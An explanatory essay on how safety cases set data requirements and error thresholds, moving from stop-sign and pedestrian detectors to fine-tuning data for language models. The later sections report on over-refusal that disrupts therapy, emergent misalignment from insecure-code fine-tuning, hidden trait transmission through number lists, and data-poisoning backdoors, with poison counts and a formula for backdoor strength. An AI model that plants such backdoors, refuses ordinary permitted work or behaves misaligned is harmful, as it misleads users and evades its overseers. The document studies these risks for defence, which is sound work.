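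Loss weighting keeps the same examples but makes errors on some of them count for more during training. It seems a natural way to apply a severity weight, since developers could count a miss on a rainy night four times. Rolf and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each example's error by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. It had little effect in the certificate and income tasks and made the predicted book ratings worse. They found that it helped most when one group was almost absent from the data, but that it helped less than having a good mix to begin with.

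Reweighting can also increase the error that a safety team wants to reduce. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines simple classifiers on data with two groups that had different rates of positive cases. When the smaller group had the higher rate, reweighting made the classifiers miss 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points more of its positive cases. One classifier had missed almost equal shares of positive cases in both groups before reweighting, but afterward the shares differed by 4.3 points. Overall accuracy never changed by as much as 0.1 points, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

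Synthetic examples can be much quicker to obtain than real ones. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a system that looks for bubbles in pipettes. A usable picture of a real bubble took about 21 seconds to produce, while an image generator made about 100 acceptable pictures a minute at roughly two cents each. But a model trained only on synthetic pictures did markedly worse on real ones.

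Training on a mix of real and synthetic images usually works better than training on either alone. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), adding synthetic images improved the results by 6.65% over real images alone, while using only synthetic images improved them by 0.44%. The detector trained only on real images missed the runway in one real night-time photograph, but all those trained with synthetic images found it. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that synthetic images reduced the number of real images needed, with the largest benefit when developers had only a tenth of the real data.

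The best proportion of synthetic to real images varies widely. For driving in rural China, *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) reports the best results with one synthetic image for every two real ones, and worse results with too many synthetic ones. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which accuracy peaked at four synthetic images for every real one.

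Real images of a condition are hard to replace with synthetic ones. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a model trained on real night images scored 24.50 on night scenes, compared with 21.34 for one trained on synthetic night images. But the model trained on synthetic night images scored higher in fog, at 48.40 against 46.15. A stop-sign team should therefore measure the miss rate in every cell after adding synthetic images of rainy nights.

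### From a failed test back to the data

If a finished model fails verification, Ashmore and colleagues send the work back to data management or model learning, depending on the results. For the stop-sign detector, the learning curve can help the team choose. If misses on rainy nights were still falling when the team last added pictures, adding more will probably help. If the curve has flattened, the team should look at the model, the camera or the ODD first.

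When the problem is the data, the team needs to write a new requirement for the kind of sign the detector misses. If most of the misses involve signs half hidden by wet branches, the requirement might be 5,000 such signs from at least 200 different nights, with the number of signs taken from a learning curve for that condition. The team should collect the pictures on new drives, because the test pictures have to stay out of the training data.

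Suppose a detector misses 1 sign in 300, or about 5 of the 1,500 in its test set. If the developers train on those 5 pictures, the next version may pass the test and still miss 1 in 300 new signs.

Repeated testing weakens the evidence even if nobody copies a picture. A detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 500 has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the team tests ten such versions, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers who see detailed scores can also pick changes that happen to suit those 1,500 signs, which makes a lucky pass even more likely.

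The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for every attempt, but that soon becomes expensive, so the team can keep two sets instead. Developers study the model's mistakes on a diagnostic set as often as they like, and refresh it with new pictures as they use it up. An independent team keeps the other set hidden from the developers and tells them only whether each version passed.

The sealed set then has to be large enough for the number of attempts. To allow five attempts with a total risk of 5%, each attempt must have at most a 1% chance of passing a detector at the limit. That takes about 2,300 signs without a miss, instead of 1,497. The team can reuse the same signs for all five attempts, because the developers learn from a failure only that the detector failed. After a fifth failure, the team would need a new sealed set, which for rainy nights would mean driving past another 77,000 stop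 signs.

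## Where the numbers in published safety cases came from

The calculations for test data start from a tolerable error rate. In the published examples that are complete enough to check, engineers usually name a hazard but derive few of their numbers from it. Some of the other numbers come from earlier papers, and some have no stated source.

The fullest example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within 4 seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects anything that looks unlike the training data. The ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with a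 top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Borrowed error rates

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but so is the controllability, because the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the severity is high and the controllability very low, because the driver cannot counteract it. They do not give an exposure rating or a tolerable rate for either hazard. Their performance targets came from elsewhere:

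| SMIRK's target | Source of the number |
|---|---|
| Correct detections in 93% of images within 80 metres | An example in AMLAS |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres | "Inspired by" a 2019 study by Henriksson and others |
| At most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres | The same study |
| At most 1 miss in 5 consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | Gauerhof and colleagues for the 1 in 5; no source for the 99% |
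| Position correct to within 50 centimetres | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Detection once a collision is less than 4 seconds away | An earlier braking system, then checked against braking distances |

Borg and colleagues checked the 93% target in a feasibility analysis and again in system tests. These checks showed that the model could reach 93%, but not that 93% was safe. Whether 93% is safe depends on how often the car is about to hit a pedestrian and how often the driver also fails to brake, and the paper gives neither figure.

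SMIRK is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians but to make false detections in at most 0.1% of images. The stricter limit on false detections fits the hazard ratings, and is reasonable if drivers can correct only the misses. But the ratings don't explain why one limit should be 70 times the other, rather than 7 or 700 times.

The 4-second limit has better support. At 70 km/h the car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the other targets.

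The 93% target also depends on the balance of the test set. Borg and colleagues divide the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. In the verification data, about 3.7% of the images within 80 metres had no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored about 96.3%. If such images had made up more than 7% of the set, no detector could have met the target.

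Siemens engineers working on a driverless regional train also found it hard to connect a threshold to safety. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a method for turning each item on a list of known AI problems into requirements that a team can check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to wrong labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness in the train's track detector. Checking a requirement usually needs a threshold, but Zeller and Schnitzer say that a problem's effect on the safety of the whole train "may not be clearly determinable". They therefore leave the choice of threshold to a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. The team may choose well, but an assessor cannot redo its judgement like a calculation.

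Other railway researchers have found a firmer starting point in the performance of human drivers. EU rules allow a simpler approval process for a computer vision system whose functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces, but little data had been published on how well drivers spot obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle, taken at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and colour contrasts. A team could require its detector to do at least as well as the drivers in each of those conditions. The team would then have a threshold and some of its cells, provided that human drivers perform safely enough.

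Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, start from the tolerable hazard rates for safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels, rather than from a borrowed accuracy target. They conclude that a single detector based on machine learning cannot achieve those rates, so they use two independent detectors and assume there is an obstacle if either reports one. They first run a statistical test of whether the two detectors are independent.

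### Lists of conditions

Gauerhof and colleagues, whose limits SMIRK reuses, wrote five completeness requirements for their pedestrian detector. All five use the word "sufficient". The data must include a sufficient range of environmental conditions, pedestrians, distances, degrees of concealment and effects of system failures. Gauerhof and colleagues don't say how many examples would be sufficient, or how a team would find out.

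They then checked JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their requirements for a car in the UK:

- **Crossings:** JAAD has 25 videos of people using marked or signalled crossings, but none from the UK, and no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights).
- **Pedestrians:** It includes children and a man pushing a buggy. It lacks people with disabilities, people with umbrellas or waterproof jackets, and anyone running. Gauerhof and colleagues also found too little variety in skin colour and ethnicity.
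- **Weather and light:** There is some snow and rain but no fog or sunset.
- **Distance:** Most pedestrians are very close to the car, while the detector has to find them from at least 50 metres away.
- **Failures:** No images show the effects of faults such as a scratched lens.

Only the requirements on the camera's format and position clearly passed. The check was useful because anyone planning to train on JAAD would learn from it that the dataset has no fog. But almost all the failures concern things that are missing or nearly missing. If JAAD had contained ten foggy videos, the word "sufficient" would not have helped anyone decide whether ten were enough.

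Gauerhof and colleagues also suggest comparing the detector's performance on groups and on individuals, and adding pictures of groups if it does worse on them. This is a better basis for a threshold because it uses the model's errors. In their results for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, the average miss rate rose from 8% when nothing hid them to 26% when something hid more than three-quarters of the body, so more data on hidden pedestrians might help. The detector missed fewer small pedestrians in snowy scenes than in the whole dataset (39% against 47%), but this is harder to interpret because the snow was only lying on the ground and most of the videos came from one location.

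Borg and colleagues deliberately replaced "sufficient" with more specific wording. SMIRK's data must include "all types of pedestrians", for example, and all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A simulator makes this nearly possible. They used eight human figures and ran 616 scenarios with each:

- 560 scenarios in which the pedestrian crosses the road, from 2 sides × 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 starting distances
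- 56 scenarios in which the pedestrian walks or runs along the road, from 2 directions × 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road

This gives 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes, such as cones, that should not trigger the brakes. An assessor can reproduce the total but cannot work out why the step sizes were chosen. The starting distances are 10 metres apart and the crossing angles are 20 degrees apart, and Borg and colleagues do not report testing whether the detector behaves differently between those values.

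The list of pedestrian types came from the simulator's catalogue rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics, so "all types of pedestrians" means only the types in that catalogue. Its children are all boys and its road workers are all men.

A traceability matrix links 12 requirements on the model to 19 requirements on the data. For example, it links the 50-centimetre position limit to the accuracy of the labels. Like the traces that ISO/PAS 8800 requires, it does not specify how much data is needed. None of the six performance targets is linked to the balance requirements, and the target for sequences of five images is not linked to any data requirement, even though the model could easily miss a pedestrian several times in a row if the training data lacked pedestrians of that kind.

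In the AMLAS stop-sign example, the demand for every viable combination of features comes from the robustness requirement. Paterson and colleagues chose the levels of each feature with domain experts, but did not show that a miss becomes more likely or more harmful from one level to the next.

### Counts and proportions

Paterson and colleagues require the same number of images of each road sign, but their three safety requirements all concern stop signs. They did not analyse what happens when the car misses any other sign, so the hazard analysis cannot be the reason for requiring as many images of deer warning signs as of stop signs.

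The BSI example has the same requirements, and Hawkins sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. He explains neither that share nor the total of about 52,000 images from German roads. The 43 classes would average about 240 internal test images each. If those images were independent and the detector made no mistakes on them, they would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.2% per image. The same 20% share would therefore provide more than enough images for the example's requirement of 95% correct frames, which 59 could support, but far too few for a limit of 1 in 500.

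Using German images creates another problem. Hawkins reports removing signs that do not exist in the UK, which makes the remaining images more relevant. But removing signs does not add the British ones that Germany lacks, and these must also appear in equal numbers to meet the balance requirement.

The numbers with the least explanation come from Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Their example requirements include at least 2,200 frames for a real-world test dataset and at least 10,000 annotated images for training and tuning a model that labels every pixel. They show how to test the second requirement at its boundary. A dataset of 10,000 annotated images passes, while one of 9,999 fails, as does one of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated.

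These tests would catch a counting error, but not a bad requirement. At 30 frames per second, 2,200 frames could come from 73 seconds of video on one sunny street. Abbaspour and colleagues consider the 2,200-frame requirement proper and ask reviewers to check that it traces to higher-level safety requirements, but don't show that trace.

SMIRK's share of images without pedestrians also came from a source unrelated to hazards. The training tips for YOLOv5, the detection software it uses, recommend up to 10% such images and mention that a well-known dataset has 1%. Borg and colleagues used about 2%. These images train the detector to avoid false detections, which can cause ghost braking, the hazard that drivers can't control. Without the anomaly detector, the model made false detections in 0.21% of verification images within 80 metres, about twice the limit. More images of other objects might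 have helped. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

Gauerhof and colleagues' balance rule asks for a "comparable representation" of each relevant class and feature. Borg and colleagues replaced it with requirements for fairness by gender and age, and compared their dataset with Swedish statistics on pedestrians:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK dataset |
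|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 or over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 or over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

They report designing the dataset to resemble fatal accidents, with extra women for fairness. Matching deaths is sensible because a group's share of deaths reflects both exposure and severity. However, they used one child, four men and three women from the catalogue, and giving each figure the same 616 scenarios produces these percentages regardless of the accident statistics.

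The table also describes the dataset as a whole, although training and verification used different parts of it. The training data contains two men and one woman, all adults. The verification data contains a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and the child. The dataset can therefore meet a requirement that "the data" include children even though the model never trained on one.

### The pedestrians SMIRK missed

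Keeping the child out of the training data made the verification results more informative. The table covers all distances, but the targets apply only up to 80 metres.

| Figure | Images with the figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
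| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The detector alone missed the child more than 50 times as often as either adult. Borg and colleagues found that most of these misses occurred when the child was more than 80 metres away and took up very few pixels. Within 80 metres, the complete system missed the child in only 0.6% of images, so the detector had evidently learned enough from three adults to recognise a nearby child. The distant misses could be due to the child's size, the lack of children in training or both. Training a second model with a child figure would help separate these causes, but the team would then need a different child figure for the test.

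The detector recognised the construction worker almost perfectly, but the anomaly detector then rejected him in about 2,500 images, probably because his clothes were unlike anything in the training data. The anomaly detector had learned what was normal from the same three adults. Under SMIRK's rules, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, it stays rejected, so one mistake can cause a long run of misses.

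The anomaly detector added misses only within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of them. This is above the 7% limit, but the combined rate for all three figures was 3.2%, and SMIRK passed. Borg and colleagues checked separately that the system met its targets for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but did not report the same check for the worker.

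The target for sequences is stated inconsistently. The requirements allow at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences contained more than one miss, so SMIRK met the limit in the tables but not the one in the requirements. If the limit had come from a calculation, an assessor could repeat the calculation to find out which version was right.

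In the system tests, SMIRK braked as soon as it should have in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, which together covered every pair of conditions. It still hit two pedestrians who started only 15 and 20 metres away. Twenty-five scenarios would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 11% even if they were a random sample.

### Derived and inherited numbers compared

| Case | Hazard named? | Error rate derived? | Cells derived? | Counts derived or inherited? |
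|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK (Borg and colleagues) | Yes, missed pedestrians and ghost braking | No, mostly reused from earlier work | Partly, from the ODD and the simulator's catalogue | Scenarios follow from the grid; share of images without pedestrians inherited |
| Pedestrian crossing (Gauerhof and colleagues) | Yes, failing to stop for a pedestrian | No, based on what the next component tolerates | Partly, from the ODD but mostly without ranges | No counts given |
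| AMLAS stop signs (Paterson and colleagues) | Yes, missed and false stop signs | Steps described, but without figures | Yes, from the robustness requirement | Equal class sizes, a convention |
| BSI road signs (Hawkins) | Yes, as in AMLAS | As in AMLAS | As in AMLAS | 52,000 images and a 20% test share, unexplained |
| Qualcomm's examples (Abbaspour and colleagues) | Not for these numbers | No | No | 2,200 frames and 10,000 images, unexplained |
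| Driverless regional train (Zeller and Schnitzer) | Implied, missed obstacles | No, left to expert judgement where the effect is unclear | Not described | No counts given |

These engineers could fairly reply that they were demonstrating a method. Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Hawkins describes the BSI example as a single iteration of a process that normally has many, and Abbaspour and colleagues use their numbers only to illustrate types of test. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that their project could not show, among other things, that synthetic data is close enough to real data or that the model is reliable in corner cases. They also say it is unclear whether SMIRK's safety case, though huge, is complete and detailed enough.

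Companies may have better derivations that they keep private. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, which would help explain why the public examples are demonstrations.

But other teams copy numbers from demonstrations. The 93% was an example in AMLAS before it became a requirement in SMIRK. The 50-centimetre limit began as a judgement about a city crossing and now applies to a rural road. Borg and colleagues published their safety case for others to reuse, and anyone who does may copy both numbers again, with more citations for them.

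### Questions for an assessor

An inherited number can still be adequate. To check, a team can work out how often the hazard would occur if the model only just met that number, then compare the result with the tolerable rate. An assessor first has to find out whether anyone has done this. The table lists six questions to ask about any threshold, and the last column has the answers for the illustrative stop-sign detector, which has to find 1,497 signs without a miss.

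| Question | Answer that shows the number was inherited | Answer for the 1,497 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard does the number limit, and how often may that hazard occur? | "The guidance uses this figure in its example." | The car may enter a junction without stopping once per 100,000 miles |
| What would the number be if the tolerable rate were ten times lower? | "The same." | About 15,000 |
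| What happens just below the threshold? | "The dataset fails its check." | With 1,400 signs, confidence falls from 95% to 94% |
| What counts as one example? | "An image." | One encounter with a sign, however many frames show it |
| Which groups or conditions have to meet the limit separately? | "None, we use the overall score." | Every cell for which the team claims a miss rate below 1 in 500 |
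| Why did the team choose this number, and when? | "We confirmed that the model could reach it." | The team calculated it from the miss rate and the confidence level before testing |

A team that invented its justification afterwards will find the question about a rate ten times lower the hardest to answer, because it has to produce a new number and show how it got there. Asking this question would also have exposed the weak derivation in the lane-centring case study, where a safety target ten times stricter barely changes the permitted error rate.

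## Curating fine-tuning data for general-purpose models

Unlike a stop-sign detector, a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no single task or known ODD. People ask it for recipes, legal advice or help after a breakup, in any language, and nobody can list all the conditions it will meet. Developers fine-tune such models, often on a few thousand requests with good answers. They still have to decide what those examples should cover and how many they need.

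AMLAS gives little direct help with curating fine-tuning data for general-purpose models. Paterson and colleagues note that they deal mainly with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. They also write that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system with a known role, environment and set of hazards. A general-purpose model has none of these until someone applies it to a particular use.

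### What can stand in for an ODD

The best substitute is a named deployment. *DriveSafe* (2026), for example, covers only language-model assistants for drivers. It lists 129 categories of risk and gives one hand-written prompt for each. One prompt is enough to define a category but not to test it, and *DriveSafe* suggests paraphrasing the prompts to build larger sets.

A company that sells access to its model cannot name every deployment, but it can write a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Forbidden uses need data as much as permitted ones do, because some people will still ask for help with a burglary, for example, and the model has to recognise the request. By contrast, a car whose ODD excludes snow can stay off snowy roads, so its team can manage without pictures of them.

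A list of harms helps in rating severity, but exposure has to be estimated from usage data. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) draws its list of harms from research on the risks of psychotherapy, interviews with clinical and legal experts, and established clinical criteria.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, and clinicians found such content in 6 of 600 random conversations, or 1%. These figures are not directly comparable because one counts weekly users and the other counts conversations. But exposure clearly depends on the deployment,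 so a developer should measure it for its own product.

Engineers have also begun to apply STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions, to language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety-case scenario and finds causes that less structured methods may miss. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists' changes to a language model as control actions and examines what happens if they make a change incorrectly, at the wrong time or not at all. A team could analyse each new batch of fine-tuning data in the same way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that produces hazard analyses. One hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

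STPA does not supply the tolerable error rate or the exposure of each cell, so a team still has to find them elsewhere.

### Harmful compliance and wrongful refusal

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists unsafe actions by engineers who oversee a company's most advanced model. These include failing to shut down a model that has stopped responding and shutting down one that is working normally. Similarly, a model can err by refusing too little or too much. Harmful compliance means helping with a request the model should have declined, while wrongful refusal means declining a request it should have helped with or answering so cautiously that the answer is useless.

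In medicine, wrongful refusal can deprive people of treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models tended to disrupt the exercise by calming the patient, offering false reassurance or adding crisis hotlines. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. The scores came from a panel of language models, so they are evidence of departures from the therapy but don't measure harm to patients.

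Ash illustrates the trade-off. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, it gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. But when asked questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very low risk, it answered directly only 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. Indirect answers can still be helpful. Several of the researchers who reported both results work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

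Counting refusals cannot replace measuring harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so many of their answers were safe without being refusals. As one small model trained for longer, it gave fewer harmful answers but complied more often. Someone judging safety by refusals would have concluded that the model was becoming less safe.

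Each hazard therefore needs its own limit and its own test prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three sets of harmful prompts and three of harmless ones. Two of the harmless sets contain prompts that resemble jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards). An overcautious model is most likely to fail on these prompts.

### How much safety data to use

In an early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and varied the number of added safety examples from 100 to 2,000. Most of these examples were refusals of harmful requests. Adding 500 to 1,000 made the models substantially less harmful. With 2,000, a model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

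Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 ordinary examples, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the percentage. The results therefore do not establish a general rule of 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 3% of the data. Bianchi and colleagues also did not know whether larger models would need the same number.

Newer results suggest that the content of the examples matters at least as much as their number. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built Less is Safer (LIS), a dataset of 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers and 1,200 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. They compared it with two larger datasets, TRIDENT-Edge and WildJailbreak, on two models. The table gives the average rates of harmful compliance and wrongful refusal across their tests.

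| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA3.1: harmful compliance | LLaMA3.1: wrongful refusal | Qwen3.5: harmful compliance | Qwen3.5: wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 examples | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Only LIS's kind of harmful requests, 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Only LIS's kind of harmless requests, 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
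| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

On LLaMA3.1, using eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data changed the rates of harmful compliance and wrongful refusal by at most a few points. Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless ones halved wrongful refusals but doubled harmful compliance. The same 2,400 LIS examples produced more than twice as much harmful compliance on Qwen3.5 as on LLaMA3.1, so a team cannot rely on an amount that worked for another model.

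Li and colleagues rank the datasets by a combined score (F1) that weights the two errors equally, and LIS comes first on both models. Equal weighting is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot. But on Qwen3.5, LIS led to about three and a half times as much harmful compliance as the full TRIDENT-Edge dataset, so a team with a strict limit on harmful compliance might have to reject the dataset with the best combined score. Similarly, a stop-sign detector could have high average precision and still be dangerous.

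Safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total. Without safety examples, a Llama3 model gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful test prompts. Adding random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered this to 7.5%, but adding random examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised it to 59%, which *DataRx* attributes to noisy, low-quality samples. Choosing the Aegis examples with the longest answers also raised it, to 54%. All three mixtures would have met a requirement that 1% of the data consist of safety examples.

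The wording of the answers also affects how often a model wrongly refuses requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety training sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. At every size, models wrongly refused less often when their examples only explained why a request was a problem than when the examples contained an explicit refusal.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more examples improved safety less and less, while wrongful refusals noticeably increased. In *DataRx*, more Aegis examples sometimes made harmful answers more common again. The learning curves used for stop signs cannot represent such a reversal.

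### Effects outside the cell

The calculation of the best mix of stop-sign pictures also assumed that examples from one cell do not affect the others. This assumption can fail badly in fine-tuning. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming.

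The fine-tuning data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. For example, it suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions were a small selection, so these rates don't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

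Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content. A data team that counted examples of insecure code would have put both versions in the same cell, although only one caused broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

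Inspecting each example may not reveal the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The remaining sequences would have looked like harmless arithmetic practice to a reviewer, but a second model trained on them still became misaligned.

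A team therefore needs to test the model on unrelated subjects after every change to the data, even if the new examples all concern one topic. The tests should also include questions in the style of the training examples, because Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as code.

### Poisoned data and limits stated as percentages

The share of bad examples in training data can be a misleading measure of their danger, though developers often use it. Experiments with poisoned data, which someone has altered to plant an unwanted behaviour, show why. The planted behaviour is usually a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

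In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference.

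The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples remained about as effective. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would persist after realistic safety training, so the 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished product.

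*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) instead kept the percentage of harmful examples constant while increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 16% to 63%. Longer training on the larger sets may have contributed, but under a limit on the percentage, all the sets would have counted as equally safe.

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used answering in German as a harmless substitute for a dangerous trait. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without the instruction, the trained model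 answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. Testing the suspicious data alone would therefore have made it look harmless.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples, some of which showed an assistant cheating on a graded task under a special instruction. When all the examples showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% did, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a normal safety test would have missed the change. The increase did not occur when the clean examples were unrelated maths problems.

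They suggest that, with only poisoned examples, the model cannot tell whether the trait goes with the task or with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task remove the doubt. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor is:

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and q = 1, poisoning 1% of the examples gives a strength of 6% in a dataset of 10,000 and 87% in a dataset of a million.

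The formula is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes work without any clean data. The language experiments used just two small models. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple image classifier for handwritten digits, so makers of stop-sign detectors have reason to check for it too.

These findings may seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data made little difference. One possible explanation is that their fine-tuning sets always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and properly answered examples of the same kind, and so already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

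A limit such as "at most 0.1% of examples may be harmful" does not control the risk, because it allows 10 harmful examples in a set of 10,000 and 1,000 in a set of a million. A fixed limit on the number of harmful examples is better but still incomplete, because their effect depends on the rest of the data. A team should record how many examples come from each source and what it mixed them with, then test the model trained on the whole mixture. The tests should include prompts that resemble each source, since a backdoor may appear only on those prompts.

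### A health assistant for people in crisis

Suppose a company is building a health assistant and wants it to respond safely to people who may harm themselves. The company's figures here are illustrative. The assistant has 10 million conversations a year, and 1% of them, or 100,000, involve someone in crisis. The company will accept at most 10 conversations a year in which the assistant overlooks the crisis, gives dangerous information or turns the person away without help. The tolerable failure rate is therefore 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations.

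The arithmetic is the same as for the car, but the figure of 10 is harder to justify. Engineers can estimate how often a car that enters a junction without stopping will hit something, but nobody has an equally firm estimate of how often a bad answer leads to a death. The company could use trained crisis counsellors as a benchmark, much as Paterson and colleagues use careful drivers, though it would first have to measure how often counsellors fail.

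The company also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, such as 1 in 200 ordinary conversations. Under that limit, the assistant could still wrongly refuse about 49,500 people a year, including nurses who ask about overdose symptoms. Writing down both limits makes the company defend this trade-off openly.

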